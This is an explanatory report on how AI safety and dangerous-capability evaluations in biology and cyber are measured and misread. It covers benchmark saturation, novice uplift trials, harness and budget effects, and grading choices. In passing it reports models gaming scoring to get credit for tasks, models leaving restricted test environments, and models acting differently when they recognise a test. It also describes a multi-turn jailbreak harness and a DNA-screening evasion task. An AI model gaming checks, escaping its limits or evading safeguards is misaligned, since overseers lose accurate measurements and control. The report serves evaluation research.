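Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a*, determines how quickly that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. Researchers estimate all three from a table of which models got which questions right.

The amount a tester learns about a model's ability from one question is called the item information:

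I = *a*² P(1 − P)

Suppose *a* is 1.5. If the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, P is 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.56. If the model's ability is 3 units above the difficulty, P is about 0.989 and the information is 2.25 × 0.989 × 0.011, or about 0.024. The tester learns about 23 times less because a correct answer was almost certain. The formula is symmetrical, so a question that is 3 units too hard is equally uninformative.

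On a test of 100 such questions, a model whose ability matches their difficulty will get about 50 right, and a model one unit stronger will get about 82. Models 3 and 4 units above the difficulty will get about 98.9 and 99.8. These two models are also one unit apart in ability, but their scores differ by less than one question, so progress barely shows in the scores once a test is saturated.

Discrimination also matters, because it is squared in the formula. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it varied about tenfold within every benchmark they studied. The most discriminating question could therefore be worth about a hundred of the least discriminating, if each is compared at the point where it is most useful. About ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit the model, were enough for a good estimate of the full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which would cut the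 cost of running those benchmarks by 97 to 99%.

But a shorter test still has all the faults of the longer one. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, reproducing a benchmark's score with fewer questions doesn't show that the score predicts safety in deployment. Ai2 raises another concern, more closely related to accountability. The estimates that identify the most informative safety questions would also let someone remove them, leaving a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass. Ai2 decided that openness was worth the risk, partly because tools for trimming tests already exist.

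The estimates can also be unreliable, because there are few models compared with the thousands of people who sit a human exam. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and analysed each half separately. For AdvBench, another refusal test, the 25 questions that seemed sharpest in one half kept only 28% of that apparent sharpness in the other. Adding assumptions about which values were plausible raised this to 68%.

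The results also depend on which models were tested. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a statistical audit of HarmBench, describes saturation as a property of a dataset relative to a particular group of models. A test can be saturated for this year's leading models and still be useful for the smaller models that people run on their own computers.

### Biology tests near the ceiling

The clearest use of the method for frontier risk is in biology. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined item response theory with a classification of what the tasks involve to find out what benchmark data can reveal about what AI can do now that it couldn't before. "Dual-use" knowledge has both peaceful and harmful applications.

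They found that many of the tasks are no longer informative because models are now so far above the tasks' difficulty that success is nearly certain. A set of harder tasks still distinguishes between models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk.

An overall average can easily hide this. Suppose leading models always answer 80 of a test's 100 questions correctly, and a new model raises the success rate on the other 20 from 30% to 60%. The overall score rises from 86 to 92, which looks like a modest improvement, although success on the hard questions has doubled. A company or regulator that looked only at the average could miss the change that matters most.

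Ellison and colleagues describe the link between the difficult tasks and real-world risk as theorised, and scores alone can't confirm it. Item response theory can show that a task is hard and that it distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones, but an obscure question about the history of virology might meet both criteria and still be useless to an attacker. According to a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, no purely statistical procedure can establish that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

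*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* shows biology tests losing their usefulness in broadly the same order. The paper, written when OpenAI's o3 was among the best models, reports signs of saturation in the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP and in PubMedQA, a test of questions about biomedical research. Meanwhile, the best score on a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test had risen more than fourfold, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

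The full Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%, whereas the latest models in spring 2026 scored between 55% and 61%. One way to read such figures is to ask how much of the distance between the experts and a perfect score a model has covered:

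(model's score − experts' score) / (1 − experts' score) = (0.61 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.5

The best model was halfway there.

This may explain why specialists appear to disagree about saturation. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that all the publicly documented biology benchmarks have rapidly saturated, including those focused on practical laboratory skills. SecureBio, which created the virology test, says that models have passed the expert baselines and are still improving. Once models beat the experts, a developer can no longer cite the test as evidence that its model lacks expert knowledge, but the test can still rank models until they reach the top of the scale. A score of 61% on the virology test left room to measure further progress.

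Tests in which a model carries out a task leave more room for doubt than tests in which it answers questions. When SecureBio evaluated an unreleased model in 2026, the model outscored all the human experts on question-and-answer tests. Its results on ABC-Bench, a set of computer-based biology tasks, were strong but less conclusive, and it didn't surpass the leading models. On ABLE, which involves designing proteins with specialised software, it matched the leading models only after SecureBio corrected for differences in how often the models refused. The model refused so often that SecureBio could do little further analysis.

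### Cyber tests have gone the same way

Public cybersecurity tests have fallen behind at least as quickly. Many use isolated tasks, such as solving a staged hacking puzzle or finding a flaw that engineers have already fixed. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He said that by the end of 2025 the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless".

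Armadin sells testing by AI hackers, so it benefits if customers think the free tests are worthless. Its agents also had extra training and help from human experts, so an ordinary user with an unmodified model might not do as well, but a well-funded attacker could also pay for training and experts. Slater is not alone in reporting problems. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warns that evaluations meant to be challenging for years now saturate within months.

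Slater thinks the tests cover only the most basic skills, and that the industry is very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. He doesn't conclude that the models can carry out every kind of attack. A model might solve each kind of puzzle separately but lose track halfway through an attack that requires all of those skills in turn.

Some newer tests are designed to measure more of this. In late June 2026, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, released a benchmark that includes running code on someone else's machine, gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network. Slater also wants tests to record how much effort or money an attack takes. That would keep the tests useful for longer, because two models that both succeed can still differ greatly in how much they need.

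### What follows from a near-perfect score

As long as a model does badly on a good test of troubleshooting virology experiments, its developer can argue that a novice who wants to make a dangerous virus still faces a bottleneck. Once the model answers nearly all the questions correctly, the main premise of that argument is no longer true.

The novice might still fail with the model's help, because someone has to obtain the materials, handle them competently, and notice when the model's advice is wrong. The Hindustan Times reports that a laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI models, even though models alone do well on the virology test.

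A saturated test can't show whether a model could guide a novice through the work. If a model that could and a model that couldn't would both score 97%, that score isn't evidence either way. The developer has to find a harder test, gather other kinds of evidence, or act as though the model might have the capability, as several companies did when they added safeguards in 2025.

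## Whether high scores mean real help to people

Biology has the best evidence on whether high scores mean real help to people, because researchers have tested models alone, novices using models at a computer, and novices using models in a laboratory.

### What the virology test asks

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who worked on the Virology Capabilities Test, says that 57 virologists helped develop the test. Many of the questions come from practical problems in the virologists' own work, and the designers tried to avoid questions a search engine could answer. The test leaves out openly hazardous material.

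Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones. Virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the virologists got 22.2% of the questions right.

That sounds very poor for experts, but one wrong judgement about one statement spoils the whole answer. Suppose a question has five statements, and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is:

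0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.22

In April 2026, SecureBio evaluated an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its biological content filters switched off. It scored 52.0%. By the same arithmetic, it would have judged about 88% of statements correctly. The per-statement percentages are only illustrative, because real questions have between four and ten statements and mistakes on the same question are probably correlated. But a model that more than doubles the experts' score may still be wrong about one statement in eight, compared with one in four for the experts.

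Scores also vary with how the tester runs the test. SecureBio says that 52.0% was higher than the score of any leading model it had tested, yet the Hindustan Times reported 55% to 61% for the latest models that spring. The testers might have used different sets of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers only the questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. It also counts 279 questions in the full test, while SecureBio counts 322.

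AI Frontiers treats the score as a reasonable proxy for useful skill in virology. Only a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes. The commentary argues that if models give the same skills to hundreds of millions of users, the probability that someone deliberately releases a pathogen grows by orders of magnitude. The *Beam Model Technical Report* more cautiously says that the test measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

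The argument from AI Frontiers holds only if an untrained person can use a model's answers roughly as a virologist uses their own knowledge. The test can't show whether this is true, because it includes no untrained people.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could compare the models' answers.

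The trial consisted of two experiments. In the first, ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects like English, film and psychology, took the question-and-answer tests over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. In the second, another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work either with or without the models.

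| Task | Time allowed | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices did better with the models on every set except one of the eight, Long-Form Virology, a virus-design task in several stages. Zhang and colleagues think the models didn't help there because everyone was given the key scientific paper and could read about the right method instead of searching for it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

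Across all the tasks, the paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is actually an odds ratio, and the odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, so the calculation goes:

- odds without models: 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053
- odds with models: 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22
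- accuracy with models: 0.22 / 1.22 ≈ 0.18

This is close to the paper's own figure of just over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect.

The novices with models also beat the experts on the virology test, where the experts scored 22.2%, and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where the experts scored 31.0%. The second test is similar but covers pathogens that specialists consider especially open to misuse. The experts did better on general molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. But these comparisons favor the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had at most 30.

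The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. On LAB-Bench, the set of practical research questions, the models scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%. The novices' final answers left out some of what the models could have provided, perhaps because the novices couldn't tell which suggestions to trust. About half of the novices expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

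Results on Humanity's Last Exam seem to show the opposite, since assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But this is weak evidence that novices and models do better together, because the trial used only 18 of the exam's questions, with one participant on each, and a few participants found exam questions posted in full online.

A participant in this kind of trial can also do well by passing on what a model said. Four in five of those with access reported getting direct answers to key questions. That counts as uplift, which is right if the danger lies in obtaining an answer, but it is much weaker evidence that the person could act on it. Even with the models, participants who reported being 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time, and in a laboratory a confident mistake can waste days of work.

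### Tasks between a quiz and a laboratory

Some benchmarks require a model to produce something a laboratory could use. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models programming tools and three tasks. The models had to design short pieces of DNA that fit together into a longer one, disguise such pieces so that a supplier's safety screening wouldn't recognise them, and write code for a liquid-handling robot. A program checked the results against fixed criteria and gave partial credit.

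For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists who had doctorates or equivalent experience and had programmed in Python for at least two years. The biologists spent a total of 175 hours on the tasks, with a limit of five hours per task.

| Task | Experts' average | Range of models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% | 70–100% |
| Evading screening | 22% | 39–78% |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 51–100% |

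The models' figures exclude refused attempts. Three models refused the screening task every time and another refused more than 90% of attempts, so its row covers only four models. The models did worst on this task, which has no published method to follow.

The experts' scores probably understate what they can do. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with specialised software or by hand, not by writing a program. Several experts lost marks for coding errors. Only nine to thirteen of them supplied results for each task, so the averages are imprecise. The benchmark is good evidence that models can do this work on a computer, but weaker evidence that they are better biologists than the experts.

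Liu and colleagues then tried the robot task in a real laboratory. A person gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions for a commercial DNA-assembly kit, photographs of the robot's work surface, and the locations of the materials. The model wrote the code, and the person ran it and gave the model any error messages. All three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA.

The robot did the pipetting, which shows how automation could reduce the need for manual skill. The experiment covered only three attempts at one well-documented procedure, though, and someone still had to set up the equipment. The model did better than it had in simulation, probably because it was always shown its errors and could try to fix them.

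### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of novices doing the physical work, the 153-person trial that the Hindustan Times reported. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using models before learning which group they were in. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The models had no safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests.

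Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were either harmless to healthy people or handled with ordinary laboratory precautions. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff then measured the samples without knowing which group each came from.

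The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models and five without did so. The paper reports these two counts directly, and the counts for each separate task can be calculated from the differences and ratios it gives.

| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
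| Measuring small volumes | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a virus | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 |

The main comparison depends on just nine people who finished. If two more participants with models had finished, their group would have been ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

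Hong and colleagues sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would finish without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer did. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. Because the internet group had five completions, the group with models would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant result.

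Because the main result was so uncertain, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

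The group with models also made more partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models got that far. On average, that group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish with more time, but the trial couldn't test this.

The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, and its member companies would welcome a finding of little uplift. But the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. After the trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing a virus, but they did so before they knew who had been in which group.

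### How both trials can be right

The two trials gave participants different tasks. Novices at a computer succeeded by submitting a correct answer, while novices in the laboratory who received a correct answer still had to carry it out, notice if something had gone wrong, and then do the same for the next task. The age of the models doesn't explain the difference in results, because the trials used many of the same models.

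Hands-on skill explains some of this. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if participants mostly needed to see how to handle cells without contaminating them. Over the eight weeks, participants with models grew less confident in them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

But hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, which depends heavily on that skill. They helped least with assembling DNA, which requires more analysis at a computer. The models' suggestions for sequences and materials were often wrong. Participants who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

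Models were very good at designing DNA fragments in ABC-Bench, which seems to conflict with this result, but the tasks were different and most of the ABC-Bench models were newer. Those models could also write and run programs to check their work, whereas novices in the laboratory had to know what to ask for and whether to believe the reply. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks written by experts in technical language may overstate how useful a model is to someone who lacks the background to spot a bad answer.

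The laboratory trial is still informative about large effects. In the computer trial, models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. If they had done the same for the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks, the success rate would have been about 23%, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. That is roughly 17 of the 77 people who had access to models, but only four completed the tasks. An effect that large would be well outside the laboratory trial's 95% interval, so the gains on a computer didn't carry over in full.

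The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect, and a doubling of the success rate might matter a great deal if many people were trying. It therefore can't show that the models added no risk. It also doesn't show how close a participant came to making a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and let people do them separately.

### Trained users and newer models

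Trained biologists may get more useful information from a model than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. If so, the virology test could be a better guide to how much a model helps experts than to how much it helps novices. SecureBio had three experienced biologists spend about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The models usually gave only general advice on dangerous subjects. The testers thought such advice would probably be of limited help to novices, but might still help experienced people choose a research direction or identify the hard steps.

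This judgement is based on conversations, with no comparison group. It also conflicts with the AI Frontiers commentary, whose account of risk depends on models reaching hundreds of millions of untrained people. If models mainly help people who already have some training, the number of potential attackers grows by much less, though each has a better chance of succeeding.

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with models released in 2026. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, with biologists who hold doctorates, but they wrote plans and did no laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are changing. For now, anyone judging how much a 2026 model helps a novice has to combine recent test scores with a laboratory trial of models from the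 summer of 2025.

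## How much the result depends on how the test is run

A model's score also depends on the conditions of the test. Researchers can measure how much by keeping the model the same and changing something else, such as the software around it, the budget, the scoring rule or the wording of the questions. Some of the clearest examples come from tests of general ability, like puzzles and programming. They show how much a score can change with the test conditions, but they aren't evidence about weapons or cyberattacks.

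### The harness and the budget

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's flagship model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that includes OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model can take into account at one time.

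A model that loses track of what it has already tried in a long task will repeat its mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges (mock networks for practising attacks) when the harness used compaction, which preserves important information as a task gets longer. A tester who didn't use compaction would have underestimated the model.

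Models also perform better with a larger budget of tokens, the fragments of words that they read and write. According to OpenAI, performance in a cyber range improved by up to 59% when the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

Both of Astra's scores are correct. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, which is how ARC Prize uses it. The 99.9% is closer to what someone with OpenAI's tools could achieve. For dangerous capabilities, a figure like the 99.9% usually matters more, because a determined attacker would look for the best available tools.

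Developers have a commercial reason to find the best harness for ARC-AGI-3, because a high score is good advertising. They lack that commercial reason on tests of weapons skills, where weak elicitation does the most damage, because a high score is more likely to bring extra safeguards and a delayed release. A company might still work hard to get a high score on these tests, and OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure.

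Harnesses also affect tests of safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's specialists found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak into each exchange and kept it in place over many turns. A tester who only typed prompts by hand could have concluded that the safeguards were much stronger.

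Settings that look minor can affect a test's result. The networking company Cisco found that switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of attacks spread over several messages. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that Claude models strayed outside a restricted test environment far less often when their instructions described the environment and its rules. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges.

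### Cheating and broken questions

A test's result depends partly on what the evaluators count as success. METR, a research organisation that tests leading models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

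The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest for the same model. Cheating here means getting credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring, without doing the intended work. The estimate is higher when those attempts count as successes than when they count as failures. METR had already warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the estimates of 71 and 270 hours can't be taken literally. The set presumably contains too few very long tasks to measure such high values precisely, which would also explain why reclassifying some attempts changes the estimate so much.

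The same effect appears in an earlier model, GPT-5.4, at time horizons where estimates are more reliable. OpenAI reports that the model's results first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from cheating, and the corrected estimate was about 6 hours.

The stricter rule is reasonable if the question is whether the model can do the work, because an attempt in which it cheated doesn't show that it can. But the model might have been able to do the work without cheating, so the strict figure may be too low. Finding a way around a scoring program is also a skill, and it matters for loss of control. If a safety framework set a capability threshold at 40 hours, the model would be under it by one count and well over it by another, and the developer would have to choose which count to use.

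Tests can also contain faulty questions. In SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of the software-repair test SWE-bench, a model's repair has to pass automatic checks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions.

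The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked out the problems that models found hardest. 59.4% of those 138 problems is 82, or about 16% of the full 500. Progress could therefore appear to level off at around 84% because of the marking, and people might mistake this for a limit of the models. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Prior exposure raises scores while faulty checks lower them, so a plausible total can contain both errors.

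OpenAI audited another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the same year, and its playbook describes broken problems as common enough to be a standard risk. When a coding test rejects correct work, it makes a good product look worse, so the company has a strong reason to complain. The same fault in a test of dangerous capability would make the model look safer, and a company might have less reason to look for it.

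### Rewording the questions

The Systemic Risk Index, by Emmerson and colleagues, measures how much safety scores change when the questions do. It takes 1,188 questions from the 19 public benchmarks that the researchers assembled, and puts them to 18 models in three stages:

1. The model gets each question as originally published. These results are only for comparison, because the model may have seen the questions in training.
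2. The model gets altered versions. One is a paraphrase, and another switches between formal and casual language. A third changes the framing, for instance from "do X" to "how would one do X?". The last asks the model to reconsider the answer it has just given.
3. The model gets the question inside an invented workplace scenario, with instructions, background documents and some pressure to complete the task.

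Models grade the answers wherever a fixed marking rule won't do. The average score is the mean of the results from the second and third stages. The worst-case score keeps only the model's lowest result for each question in those two stages, and then averages these across the questions. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. Here are five of the 18 models:

| Model | As published | Reworded | In a scenario | Average | Worst case |
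|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |

Rewording the questions changed none of the 18 models' overall scores by more than about 3.5 points, and a few improved. The scenarios made a much larger difference, with seven models doing better than on the published questions and eleven doing worse. A buyer who looked only at the published questions would slightly prefer Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash to GPT-5.6 Sol, but Qwen scored nearly 24 points lower in the scenarios.

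Counting only the worst result on each question lowered every model's score, from a drop of 14.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 36.6 points for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama and Qwen have nearly the same average score, but their worst-case scores differ by more than 13 points.

Part of this fall is just arithmetic. Imagine a model that answers safely 90% of the time, at random, however someone words the question. Over five versions of a question, the chance that all five answers are safe is:

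0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

Its average would be 90 and its worst-case score 59, even though wording has no effect on it. The size of the drop therefore doesn't measure how sensitive a model is to wording. The worst-case score is more relevant than the average to what a persistent user could get, because such a user can keep trying until one version works. Even that score is probably too generous, since real attackers aren't limited to a handful of rewrites.

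Emmerson and colleagues compared the two grading models with two people who marked a sample of 96 answers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 and 0.79 between the models and the people, and 0.82 between the two people. It was lower on manipulation, at 0.66 and 0.71. Agreement on loss of control was perfect, but the sample had only five answers in that category, so the result means little.

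The graders were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has warned that grading models may favour models from the same company. The agreement with human markers is somewhat reassuring, but 96 answers spread over 18 models would be too few to reveal a modest bias.

One person compared 96 of the rewrites with the originals to check whether the request was still the same, and judged that 83% preserved the harm. The figure was only 67% for manipulation questions, and four out of eight for paraphrases of those questions. If a rewrite makes a request milder or more serious, a different answer may be appropriate, so some of the movement in the manipulation scores probably comes from changes to the test.

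The index also lets readers decide how much a model's general capability should count against it, on the grounds that unsafe behaviour is worse in a more capable model. The formula is:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is a capability score, and *w* is the weight the reader chooses to give capability, from 0 to 1. Suppose one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 50, and a less capable model has scores of 75 and 20. The more capable model leads 90 to 75 when *w* is 0 but trails 67 to 77 when *w* is 0.5. Both rankings use the same test results, and choosing between them is a judgement about risk that further testing would not settle.

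The researchers asked 21 volunteers to explore the public dashboard and rate how well they understood it. Twenty chose one of the top two ratings for knowing what the score means, but only 10 did for knowing what it does not represent. The sample is small, the volunteers were recruited for convenience, and people are poor judges of their own understanding. Still, the dashboard's designers had made a particular effort to explain its limits, and most published scores come with less explanation.

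### One message or a whole conversation

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) criticizes, among other things, tests that stop after one message and tests that count refusals. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities, so its criticisms apply mainly to tests of how models respond to requests.

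A model that refused every question about suicide would do very well on a refusal test, but it would fail to help people in crisis or direct them to someone who could. Biology and cybersecurity pose a similar problem. A good model explains how to defend a network but withholds the details of an attack, and a refusal rate can't distinguish that model from one that refuses everything. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance.

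A test that sends a model only one message can miss harmful intent. In an example from Anthropic, recounted by Business Standard, a user seeking help with a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks innocent, and the intention to target vulnerable people emerges only over the whole conversation. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

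Examples like these show that a test can miss a failure, but not how often this happens. For a sense of scale, Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that for more than half of 15 leading models, attack success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points between single-message and multi-message tests, and that some models resisted attacks better in the multi-message tests.

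Anthropic's alternative is to have a model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This kind of conversation is closer to how people extract harmful information, but it makes the score depend on the number of replies. If each reply independently has a 3% chance of being inappropriate, the model will fail about 3% of one-reply tests and 26% of ten-reply tests.

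The choice of simulated user can also affect the result. *FIGS* (2026) tests sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in long conversations where another model plays the user. Sycophancy rates barely changed when a different model played the user. But on the benchmark's other measure, switching from a DeepSeek model to Astra raised the failure rate from 17% to 42% for one tested model, from 40% to 63% for another and from 10% to 31% for a third. Each figure comes from 100 conversations, so chance is unlikely to explain increases that large.

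A longer test is more realistic, but it gives the tester more decisions to make, and two teams can easily make them differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things. One team might give each attack a single try, while another allows fifty and counts the best. The result can also depend on how the tester reaches the model. In guidance linked to its grants for wellbeing research, Anthropic tells researchers who want to measure the risk in a consumer chatbot to test the chatbot itself rather than the bare model that programmers connect to.

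### What a pass proves

All these conditions affect how strongly a reassuring result indicates that a model is safe. Suppose a model has a 10% probability of being dangerous before any testing, and every safe model passes the test. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe.

If the test catches half of the dangerous models, the other 50 pass, along with all 900 safe ones. The probability that a model which passed is dangerous is then 50 / 950, or 5.3%. If the test catches 90%, only 10 dangerous models get through, and the probability is 10 / 910, or 1.1%. In general, if *p* is the probability before the test and *d* is the share of dangerous models it catches, then:

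probability of danger after a pass = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

| Share of dangerous models caught | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Weak elicitation lowers the catch rate. A team with a good harness and a large budget might catch 90% of dangerous models, while a team with a simple harness and a small budget catches half. Either team could report that a model passed, but one that passed the weaker test would be almost five times as likely to be dangerous. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies elicit too little and so underestimate their models.

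The probability that a model is dangerous before it is tested matters just as much. A pass that is reassuring for a small model may not be for one far more capable than any before it. If a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous and the test catches 50% of dangerous models, a model that passes still has a one-in-three chance of being dangerous, and few people would accept those odds when the danger is a biological weapon.

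Running more tests helps only if they can catch different models. If two tests each independently catch half of the dangerous models, 25 of the 100 would pass both, and the probability that a model passing both is dangerous would be 25 / 925, or 2.7%. If both tests miss the same 50 models, perhaps because they use the same inadequate harness, the second pass adds no evidence and the probability stays at 5.3%. A long list of passed benchmarks can therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears.

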